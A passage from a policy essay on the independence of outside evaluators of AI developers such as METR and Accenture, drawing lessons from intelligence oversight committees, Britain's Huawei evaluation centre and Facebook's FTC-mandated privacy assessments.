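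The checklist also misses people who have just left a developer. Bak-Coleman cites a researcher who moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on a report evaluating OpenAI. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Another gap is that a developer's competitor may own a stake in the evaluator. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement. American heart-disease associations have a stricter rule for writing treatment guidelines, under which a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations affected.

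Disclosing a conflict of interest is least useful when the conflict is the evaluator's desire for future access, because almost every evaluator has it. A nonprofit that takes no fee still needs the developer to let it back in, and its staff may care more about seeing the next model than about money. The developer never has to make a threat, since everyone involved knows that it controls access. An evaluator can protect itself by agreeing with the developer on several rounds of access in advance, so that one harsh report can't end the work.

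### Gyges's case against METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators and named METR as an example. He compared the arrangement to banking, where official supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No", arguing that METR lacks independence, staff and authority.

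The case against METR's independence starts from its disclosure that some staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it had to meet the legal standard for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges would extend the rule to the evaluator's managers, who control its staff's careers.

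Gyges also traces indirect financial links between Anthropic's investors and METR. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off, and later funded a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. These links give readers a reason to want disclosure, but they are weak evidence that anyone influenced a finding, because each extra step makes it harder for a donor to reward or punish a particular report.

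METR's conduct is better evidence, and some of it counts against capture. In May 2026, METR wrote of Anthropic's argument on automated research: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In November, it said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A captured evaluator would have had little reason to publish either statement. But in at least three reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning or wording and still agreed that the risk was low. An honest evaluator would do the same if the risk really was low, so the hardest test of METR's independence will come when it thinks Anthropic's conclusion is wrong.

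Gyges counts about 35 employees at METR, few of whom work directly on evaluations, against thousands at Anthropic. A team of six can't monitor a company of that size, but it can answer a narrow question well, as METR did when it found the error in Anthropic's staff survey. The staffing objection is therefore much stronger against a claim that METR supervises Anthropic than against any one of METR's findings. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, also argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

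The hardest objection to answer is the evaluator's lack of authority, which Gyges ranks last. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision. The prospect of public embarrassment would discourage Anthropic from removing METR, though perhaps not enough if the alternative were delaying an important model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

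Gyges goes too far in accusing METR of complicity in a lie for not correcting the comparison with bank supervisors. METR had already written in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a statement about its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, that it did not intend to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR's role has grown since then, so an updated statement would be useful. Gyges also proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest, which would answer the complaint that METR applies the reasonable-outsider test to itself.

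### Can a paid firm be more independent?

Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent and to have expertise in testing advanced models. Its definition of independence includes holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR takes no cash from Anthropic but relies on it for access, equipment and some of its computing. Accenture, by contrast, takes Anthropic's money but has many other clients.

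Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, which could pay for far more staff than METR has. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, including attempts to break the models' safeguards.

A large firm can withstand the loss of one client more easily than a small one can, but the people who write the report may depend on that client much more than the firm does. If Anthropic supplies most of the work for Faculty's evaluation team, the team's managers have a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy, even if losing it would barely affect Accenture's shareholders. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a report that frightened customers away from AI models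 could hurt that business. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions rule out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. Accenture could show whether it meets them by publishing its total income from Anthropic.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company said pooled or government funding would be better than its own. The admission is to Anthropic's credit, but it doesn't weaken the incentive that the payment creates. S&P's move to charging the issuers it rates suggests that grades can drift upwards without anyone deciding to be dishonest.

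### Which remedies would work?

**Random assignment** deals with shopping because a developer can't reward leniency with the next contract. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all take the same standard measurements. AI has only a few evaluators, with different specialities, so a lottery might pick one without the right skills. A more practical version would have a public body choose from a list of qualified evaluators for each type of risk. In 2010, the US Senate approved a similar plan, in which a board would have assigned rating agencies to structured products such as mortgage bonds. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the plan with a study, and issuers continued to choose their own agencies.

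**A pooled levy** would separate the evaluator's income from any one developer. If five developers each paid $40 million a year, the pool would match Anthropic's planned spending on evaluation capacity. The levy should be based on something like revenue, so that a developer could not pay less by agreeing to fewer tests. The Gujarat trial supports central payment only as part of a package. Its pool came from money raised for the study, so it did not test whether companies would willingly pay a levy. Whoever controlled the pool would also have power over the evaluators. A government could put the same political pressure on them as it has on CAISI, and a board run by developers could cut funding to an evaluator that criticized them. Fixed terms for the pool's managers and multi-year grants would limit both dangers.

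**Rotation** is weak on its own. Gujarat's old system already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet 29% of readings under that system were false passes. The plant also chose the next auditor, so auditors still benefited from a reputation for leniency. Rotation has a serious drawback in AI as well, because an evaluator that knows a company's systems is better at noticing what is missing. Adding a second evaluator that the developer did not choose would keep that knowledge and provide a fresh view.

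**Bans on equity** are easy to adopt and worth having, but they cover only one way an evaluator can gain from a good report. A researcher with no shares today can accept a job that comes with shares next month. A ban should also cover job talks during an evaluation and for some months afterwards. A long waiting period would discourage some skilled people from becoming evaluators, so evaluation organizations would need to offer competitive pay, which requires secure funding.

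The repeat measurements in Gujarat may be the part most worth copying. A second team with the same access to the model could redo a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, without telling the evaluator in advance which ones. This would catch invented or careless results even if the developer still paid for the first evaluation. It would be less useful for checking a judgement about whether a model has hidden goals, because two honest teams can disagree and no existing instrument shows which is right.

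## What can legislators say after seeing secret programmes?

For decades, legislative committees in Washington and London have overseen intelligence agencies. Their members examine secret programmes under a duty of silence and tell the public only what the rules allow, much as AI evaluators do. They have an advantage over paid evaluators because the agencies do not pay them and cannot hire someone more lenient after a harsh report.

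### Access and clearance in Washington and London

The US Senate created its Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976, after investigations exposed assassination plots and spying on Americans. The House created its own a year later. By law, the executive branch must keep both committees "fully and currently informed", though the president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. Under the Congressional Record's *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025), the Senate committee can subpoena witnesses and documents, and every member may see every paper the committee receives.

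The same rules forbid members from disclosing classified material "in whole or in part or by way of summary". The committee can refer a member who does so to the Senate's ethics committee. A court could not punish the member for something said in a Senate debate, because the Constitution protects speech there. A member who objects to a committee report can add separate views, which the committee prints in the same volume.

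The committee can also vote to publish a secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) explains that the president then has five days to object in writing. If he does, the full Senate meets in closed session and can release the material anyway, keep it secret or send it back to the committee. The House has a similar rule. The legal blog Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate's Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014) found that the full Senate had apparently never voted to release anything under its procedure.

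In Britain, the prime minister makes the final decision on what the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) can publish. The committee has nine members, drawn from both houses of Parliament, who commit a crime if they disclose intelligence material without authority. When the ISC (2025) submitted a report on Iran, it explained that the prime minister must consider whether publishing any of it would harm the agencies' work. By convention, he replies within ten days. The committee marks each cut in the published text with asterisks.

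The Intelligence and Security Committee can require the agencies to hand over information, but ministers may withhold some of the most sensitive material, and the committee cannot summon witnesses. When an MP asked in 2026 whether the government would add that power, Jarvis (2026) replied in a written ministerial answer, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, that the existing law was designed to give the committee the access it needs.

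### The Iraq white paper

In September 2002, as Congress debated war with Iraq, several senators on the intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on the country's weapons. Such an estimate is the joint judgement of all the American intelligence agencies. Senator Richard Durbin also asked for an unclassified summary for the public. The agencies finished the secret estimate, about 90 pages long, on 1 October and released a 25-page white paper on 4 October. The Senate authorised the war a week later.

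Officials had been drafting the white paper since May, at the request of a White House committee. They then decided to take its key judgements from the new estimate, so the public was in effect reading a summary of the secret document. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the two:

| Subject | Secret estimate | Public white paper |
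|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that" Iraq has some | Iraq has some |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information"; probably at least 100 tons, possibly 500 | "Probably" a few hundred tons |
| Aluminium tubes | Energy Department: probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" unnamed specialists think they are for conventional weapons |
| Drones | Probably for biological agents; Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" say probably for biological agents |
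| A nuclear weapon within the decade | Probable; State Department's analysts dissent | Probable |
| Biological attack on the United States | If the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge | Iraq can deliver agents "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The words "we judge" showed readers that analysts were inferring that the weapons existed. The white paper left those words out and so stated the inference as a fact.

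The word "most" was misleading in a different way. The white paper reported that most specialists thought Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The four agencies that had weighed all the evidence were split two against two. The drafters reached a majority by counting two more agencies, which collect intercepts and satellite images but do not do that kind of analysis. One of the dissenters was the Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear experts. On drones, the dissenter was the Air Force, which was mainly responsible for analysing them.

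The official in charge of the white paper told the committee that he had avoided "we" for reasons of style, because he did not know whose name the paper would carry. But a 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". The drafters also said they left out the names of dissenting agencies so that Iraq would not learn that a harmless explanation for the tubes was believable. That is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but the published white paper mentioned the conventional-weapons explanation anyway.

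The committee's vice chairman, John Rockefeller, complained that the changes "broke all in one direction", according to The Spokesman-Review. This is weaker evidence of intent than it sounds, because deleting a caveat always makes a claim stronger, so a careless style rule could have produced most of the pattern. The words about the American homeland are harder to excuse, because the drafters added them and left out the conditions under which the agencies expected an attack.

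An accurate summary of the estimate would still have been wrong about Iraq, which turned out to have no stockpiles of these weapons. The committee found that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying evidence. But readers of an accurate summary would have known what the experts disagreed about.

Members of Congress had some chance to correct the picture before the vote. Bob Graham, then the committee's chairman, pressed the CIA to release more, and on 7 October it published a letter with its judgement that Iraq seemed for the moment to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States, but might become less restrained if it thought an American attack was inevitable. Any senator could also read the full estimate in a secure room, but the Washington Post later reported that no more than six had read past the five-page summary. The Heritage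 Foundation criticised the 2004 report for not examining why the committee itself had failed to scrutinise the evidence before the war.

When the committee did investigate, it had far more access than any AI evaluator has reported. Over twelve months its staff interviewed more than 200 people, made almost 100 requests for further intelligence, and received more than 30,000 pages in reply. They also asked the agencies for any intelligence that contradicted the agencies' own conclusions, and got it about a month later. METR's checklist for Anthropic included a similar request, but Anthropic could answer it with a written assurance. The White House refused to show the committee the president's daily intelligence briefs, so the committee could not fully determine what policymakers had been told.

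According to the National Security Archive, the committee also kept its findings on the white paper from the CIA's reviewers until the report came out, so that nobody could "scoop" or spin them. The public still waited 21 months for the comparison, and the war began during that time. The committee postponed the question of whether politicians' own statements had matched the intelligence, and answered it in a report published in June 2008. Four Republican members called that report "a waste of committee time and resources", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*.

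### What Ron Wyden could not say

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, spent more than two years warning the public about a programme he could not describe. The National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of millions of Americans' telephone calls, showing who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said. The agency relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain records relevant to a terrorism investigation. A secret court had accepted the government's argument that practically all call records were relevant.

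In 2011, with the law up for renewal, Senator Ron Wyden warned that when Americans learned how the government had interpreted it, "they will be stunned and they will be angry" (Wyden's office, *Secret Law*). That May, he and three colleagues proposed an amendment that would have made the government publish its official interpretation (Wyden's office, *Amendment Requires Government to End Practice of Secretly Interpreting Law*, 2011). Congress renewed the law without the amendment. In September, Wyden and Senator Mark Udall wrote to the attorney general that officials were misleading the public about their legal authority, according to PolitiFact.

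In an October letter described by KPCW, the Justice Department replied that Congress had known in detail about the secret uses of Section 215 and had renewed it anyway. That was a fair answer to the charge that the executive had acted alone. But the House intelligence committee had not shared the government's 2011 briefing paper with other House members, so some of them voted without having seen it. Voters did not know about the policy, so they could not object to it.

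At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was false. He had sent Clapper the question the day before, and his office gave Clapper a chance to correct the answer afterwards, but Wyden could not correct it publicly himself. The public learned the answer was false in June, when newspapers published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Clapper then apologised for the answer, calling it "clearly erroneous".

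Officials next defended the programme by telling Congress that NSA surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots and similar events around the world. The figure covered both the telephone records programme and a separate one aimed at foreigners abroad, which accounted for most of the cases.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members can see classified material, examined the telephone programme separately. It published its report on 23 January 2014 with two dissenting statements, according to Free Government Information. The Board had "not identified a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States, as quoted in beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*. It also found that the programme lacked a viable legal basis and recommended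 ending it. The two dissenters disagreed with the majority about the law. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

The Board's report is a good example of what a public summary can do. The Board tested a specific claim against secret files and said plainly that the claim failed. But it did so after the leak, and nobody knows whether it would have examined the programme, or been allowed to publish, if the programme had still been secret.

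Wyden's hints had some value before then, because outsiders learned from them that a secret interpretation existed and which law it concerned. The New York Times and the American Civil Liberties Union sued the government for more information about it. In March 2012 Wyden and Udall went a little further by questioning the value of an unnamed "intelligence collection operation", according to Senator Ron Wyden's office. Readers still could not tell whether the secret affected a hundred people or a hundred million, or whether Wyden was exaggerating. Similarly, if an AI evaluator can say only that it has "concerns", readers cannot tell how large the problem is or whether the evaluator is exaggerating.

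### A summary of 525 pages and a report held back for nine months

The Senate committee avoided that problem in its study of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme by publishing a lot of evidence. The committee approved the full report of more than 6,700 pages in December 2012 and voted in April 2014 to seek the release of the executive summary and findings. These came to about 525 pages, or 8% of the length of the full report, which remained classified.

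In August 2014 the government returned the summary with about 15% of the text blacked out. The committee's chairman, Dianne Feinstein, objected that the cuts removed facts that supported the findings. One dispute was over pseudonyms for CIA officers, without which readers could not tell when the same person was involved in several events. After four months of negotiation, the committee published the summary on 9 December with about 7% redacted.

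Feinstein could have asked the committee to vote for release under the Senate's own procedure. Point of Order's *SSCI's Approach to Releasing its Classified Report Weakens the Senate's Prerogatives* (2014) criticised her for leaving the decision to the executive branch. A vote might have failed, which would have weakened the committee in the negotiations. Still, the threat of a vote would have helped it negotiate with an agency that was deciding how much of the evidence against it the public could read.

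The CIA had also interfered more directly. Its inspector general found in 2014 that agency employees had improperly searched computers set aside for the committee's staff, and the CIA's director apologised.

The published summary was long enough for readers to check its reasoning. The CIA had often cited successes as evidence that its harsh interrogations worked. The committee examined 20 of the most prominent examples and found each wrong in fundamental respects, usually because the information had come from elsewhere or from a detainee before the harsh treatment began. The CIA disputed much of this. Its response and the Republican minority's views came out on the same day as the summary, and critics pointed out that the committee had relied on documents and interviewed none of the officers involved. Readers could therefore compare three accounts, which they have not yet been able to do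 with any short verdict on an AI model.

The ISC's report on Russia had a simpler problem, which was delay. The committee began its inquiry in 2017 and finished the report in March 2019. After the agencies had proposed their redactions, the committee sent it on 17 October to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, who by convention had ten days to reply. He did not clear it before Parliament dissolved for the election of 12 December. The committee's term then ended, and the new Parliament had no committee to publish the report until July 2020. The report, about 50 pages long, came out on 21 July, nine months after Johnson received it.

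According to the Institute for Government, the delay seemed to be due to the report's conclusions, not a need to protect secrets. The report criticised the government for not looking for evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 Brexit referendum. The public knew the report existed, and newspapers demanded its release throughout the campaign. METR announces a review when it begins in order to make suppression embarrassing, but Johnson accepted the embarrassment and voters went to the polls without the report. A deadline after which the evaluator may publish anyway would be better protection.

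### Why the committees are weak

The political scientist Amy Zegart argued in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that Congress has given its intelligence committees too little power and expertise, mainly because members gain little from the work. A senator on the agriculture committee can win subsidies for farmers at home and campaign on them, but one who spends months fixing a satellite programme cannot tell voters about it, and few of them would care. The House also limits how long members may serve on its committee, so many leave soon after learning the subject. Separate committees control most of the intelligence budget, so an agency that dislikes one committee's demands can look for a friendlier one.

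Elected legislators don't need the agency's money, but elections reward them for attending to what voters can see, so the problem of incentives remains. Party loyalty also influences legislators, while it mostly doesn't affect a private evaluator. A committee member may go easy on an agency because the president belongs to the same party, or attack it because the president belongs to another.

Defenders of the committees reply that outsiders see only the failures. The committees do much of their work through private questions and through instructions in a classified annex to the annual intelligence bill. An agency that expects those questions may drop a bad idea before anyone hears of it. Feinstein defended the telephone programme in 2013, which suggests that some members had stayed silent because they agreed with it. These points are plausible, and Congress's power over laws and budgets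 gives the agencies a reason to listen. But the public cannot check how often private oversight works, just as it cannot check governments' classified tests of AI models.

A committee's legal powers also help less than they seem to. A subpoena is useful only to someone who knows what to ask for, and nearly everything the committees know about an agency's operations comes from that agency. A private AI evaluator such as METR has the advantage of being able to run a model and see what it does. A senator has no comparable way to check the NSA's account of its operations. The Senate committee's 2004 report was strong partly because its staff, many of them former analysts, could compare two finished documents line by line.

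### The watchdogs in 2026

Wyden is hinting again, this time about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications abroad without individual warrants. This collection also picks up some Americans' messages. He says several administrations have relied on a secret interpretation of the law that affects Americans' privacy. In March, Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren Goes Off Again* compared this hint with his 2011 warning. Because he was right then, the new hint deserves more attention than the first one got. In April, Wyden told the Senate that the Director of National Intelligence had refused to make the matter public. He said he had left a classified explanation in a secure room for other senators (Congressional Record, 2026).

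Wyden has also sought the release of a court opinion of 17 March which, he says, describes serious abuses of Section 702. The committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, warned him of "consequences", according to The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA's Biggest Backers* (2026). Cotton and the vice chairman, Mark Warner, nevertheless asked the administration to publish the opinion by 15 May. Wyden (2026) told colleagues on 3 June that the administration had refused. The committee's leaders had again made a request, although their own rules allowed a vote on disclosure.

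In 2025, President Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. The Board needs three members for a quorum. Two of the three Democrats sued and won in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling during the appeal. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The Board members' case was still open in November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with them.

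The Board still publishes reports. In one issued in April 2026, its staff largely praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might miss threats if it searched too rarely for information about Americans. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quoted critics who said it was not a real Board report. A spokesperson replied that the full Board had adopted the rules for such reports in October 2024. The warning may be right, since these searches fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. But the 2014 report came from a board with members of both parties, and its dissents showed where they disagreed. The 2026 report carries the Board's name but lacks that safeguard, and a reader who relies on an evaluator's past reputation could easily miss the change.

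The Cabinet Office controls the staff and budget of the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), even though the committee oversees parts of the Cabinet Office. The ISC complained in 2025 that an oversight body should not be "beholden to" an organisation it oversees. Its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) called the situation "critical".

In February 2026 the House of Commons demanded government papers after revelations that Peter Mandelson, a former minister, had leaked sensitive information. The government agreed that the Intelligence and Security Committee would consider its proposed redactions, an unusual job for the committee. On 5 March the committee examined the first document and directed that the proposed redaction be made (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2026). A similar body could settle disputes between AI developers and evaluators over redactions. In Transluce's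 pilot, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's own board does this.

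## What happened when inspectors published verdicts on private systems?

In 2013 Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee complained that Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone and internet equipment, employed the people who checked that equipment for security flaws. Five years later, their work led to a harsh public verdict on Huawei's engineering. Facebook, by contrast, hired an outside accounting firm to assess its privacy controls, and the firm approved them for a period in which Facebook learned that another company had misused its users' data. Whether the inspectors were employees or outsiders mattered less than what they could test and who else saw their findings.

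### The centre that Huawei paid for

BT, one of Britain's main telephone companies, had used Huawei equipment since 2005. Officials feared that the Chinese state could exploit flaws in the equipment to intercept or disrupt calls. In 2010 the government persuaded Huawei to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where British staff with security clearance would examine Huawei's products.

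The Intelligence and Security Committee said in *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure* that it had first assumed GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, ran Huawei's evaluation centre. The committee thought a "self-policing arrangement" was highly unlikely to provide enough assurance, and wanted GCHQ to employ the staff. It also found that Huawei had only begun to release all the necessary code in March 2012, more than a year after the centre opened.

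The government kept the evaluation centre's staff on Huawei's payroll. According to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), Huawei had nondisclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for non-employees. To exert control in other ways, the government decided that GCHQ would lead the appointment of the centre's senior staff and that a new Oversight Board would report every year to the prime minister's National Security Adviser. A GCHQ executive chairs the Board and has the final say in disputes. Huawei supplies the deputy chair, and the other members include officials and telephone companies that buy Huawei's equipment.

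### What "limited assurance" meant

The HCSEC Oversight Board's early verdicts were favourable. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". But in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), the Board could give "only limited assurance" of this.

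One reason was that the centre could not match the code it read to the code in the network. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a build process turns it into a binary, which a machine runs. If inspectors repeat the build and get an equivalent binary, they know they have read the right code. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that inspectors usually could not get an equivalent binary. An AI evaluator has a similar problem if it cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use, though technical proofs might reduce this problem.

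Huawei's headquarters had also been sending the centre only a subset of the source code. When Huawei sent the code again in 2017, every package contained more than before. The favourable 2016 verdict was therefore probably based on incomplete evidence, even if nobody at the centre was biased.

*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* gives examples specific enough for other engineers to judge. One version of the software for a mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies, but still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006. Huawei's own rules told programmers to use safe functions for copying data in memory, but on one part of the base station, about 11% of direct calls to memory-copying functions used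 unsafe ones. In some places, programmers had given an unsafe function a safe one's name, which would mislead anyone checking the source code.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that deals with Huawei, found some of these problems by choosing its own test instead of relying on Huawei's account. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei described how it was supposed to manage software components and offered some high-level evidence that it did so. The NCSC then picked one component, OpenSSL, and had engineers search for it in Huawei's live development database. They found an unmanageable number of permitted versions, including some with known flaws.

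The Board used "limited assurance" to mean that it could not be confident that Britain could manage the risks of Huawei equipment in the long term. It stressed that it was not commenting on the security of the networks at the time, or suggesting that they had become more vulnerable since the previous year. But a reader who saw only the two words could have thought that the networks were about to fail. A reader could also have thought that the inspectors had done little work, even though the Board had plenty of evidence, because financial auditors use the phrase for a review that involves less testing than a full audit.

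Huawei (2019) announced that the Board had confirmed there were no "backdoors" (hidden ways into its equipment). The NCSC had said only that it did not believe the defects it had identified were the result of Chinese state interference. Since the centre could not be sure that it had read the code running in British networks, it could not rule out backdoors. Even when a verdict is critical, a company can overstate how favourable it is if the inspector found no evidence of the worst possibility.

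### The audit of the centre's independence

The government paid for the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check each year whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. The audit covered budgets, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting, but not the quality of the technical work or whether the whole arrangement made sense. In the audit published in 2019, the only formal finding was a minor one, that Huawei did not always deliver code and hardware on time.

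The audit in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) made four observations, including that Huawei had delivered six of nine hardware requests late and had let the letter giving the centre's director authority over money and staff lapse in December 2020. The Board separately disclosed that a contractual matter had, in practice, limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. This may have been the most serious threat to the centre's independence that year, but none of the audit's observations covered it. Although the Board still considered the centre independent, the case shows that an audit of procedures can miss a restriction on what inspectors are able to examine.

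The Board also reported progress in 2021. Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported during 2020, and had supplied eight builds that inspectors could match to their source code. Huawei and the telephone companies had also updated, replaced or retired about 75% of the circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system. But the centre kept finding new problems, and the Board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

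### Why the bad news came out, and why it stopped

Huawei paid for the centre but could not use its funding to secure a more lenient inspector. GCHQ led the appointment of senior staff and could veto any recruit by refusing a security clearance. The telephone companies received the centre's results directly, so Huawei could not have hidden several hundred flaws by softening the annual report. Huawei also had a commercial reason to tolerate criticism because, as the Intelligence and Security Committee pointed out, cooperating in Britain helped it show other governments that it was trustworthy. Anthropic, which pays Accenture to evaluate it, has a similar interest in its reputation, but no government agency chooses the head of Accenture's team.

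Politics may have helped too, since the United States was pressing its allies to exclude Huawei in 2019, and a British government that had let the company in for years had reason to look vigilant. But the whole Board, including Huawei's representatives, agreed to the report, and its technical detail would have been hard to invent.

The government could also stop publication. The arrangement had strong protection against Huawei's influence but almost none against a minister withholding reports. Under the Board's terms of reference, the National Security Adviser decides who receives its reports. The June 2021 report appears to be the last one published. According to City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, the Telegraph reported that Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, decided to shelve the next one. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over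 government transparency relating to Huawei* noted that it was unclear whether the Board was still writing reports.

The Board's verdict did not lead directly to a ban. In January 2020, after two years of "limited assurance", the government still allowed Huawei a restricted role. It reversed that decision in July, after American sanctions cast doubt on whether the NCSC could keep vetting Huawei's products. The Board said in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) that it had no input into those decisions. Telephone companies must remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued*.

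### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, accused Facebook in 2011 of deceiving users about how much of their information it shared with outside apps. Under an order that became final in 2012, Facebook had to obtain a privacy assessment from an independent professional every two years for 20 years. It hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

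The period assessed, February 2015 to February 2017, included a serious failure. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz app. According to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*, the collection ran from 2014 to 2016. Facebook executives learned of the misuse in December 2015, as CBS News reported, and did not tell the affected users at the time.

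PwC nevertheless concluded that "Facebook's privacy controls were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. The public saw this conclusion only after the scandal broke in March 2018. EPIC (2018), a privacy group, requested the assessments under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained a redacted copy in April.

PwC ended its opinion by stating that it was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", as quoted in Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). PwC therefore judged the controls against Facebook's own description of its programme. If a company's stated policy is to make app developers promise not to sell users' data, an assessor can confirm that every developer signed the promise without asking whether any of them kept it.

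In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" Under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray argued that people were wrong to call these reviews audits. The FTC's orders required "assessments", in which the assessor could rely heavily on management's assertions. PwC's main conclusion also closely followed the wording that the 2012 order required the assessor to certify, so readers should not have taken that wording as PwC's own.

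Outsiders cannot tell exactly where the process failed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook's privacy practices found no problems* (2018), more than half of the audit's 54 pages were completely redacted, and it was not clear whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. If Facebook did not tell PwC, then PwC's methods were too weak to find a problem that executives had known about for over a year. If Facebook did, then PwC decided that the largest known misuse of Facebook's data did not affect its conclusion. Readers could have learned which of these happened from a redaction statement that revealed no trade secrets.

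### What the 2019 order changed

In July 2019, the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook and a new order, which a court approved in 2020. The assessor must now base its work on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove one it considers unsatisfactory. The assessor reports every quarter to a privacy committee of Facebook's board. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify compliance and can face civil and criminal penalties if the certification is false.

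These rules address Gray's main complaint, and the new assessor seems to have been tougher. In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and proposed stricter limits on the company, now called Meta. Meta called the proposal a political stunt.

The FTC's order improved the evidence behind the verdict but did not give the public a better summary. A later assessment was still heavily redacted, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. The visible passages included a statement that Facebook had "in effect, created a new Privacy Program". Meta told MLex that the FTC had decided on the redactions with input from Meta and the assessor. Readers could therefore see some praise but did not learn of serious weaknesses until the FTC acted.

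### Accredited hospitals

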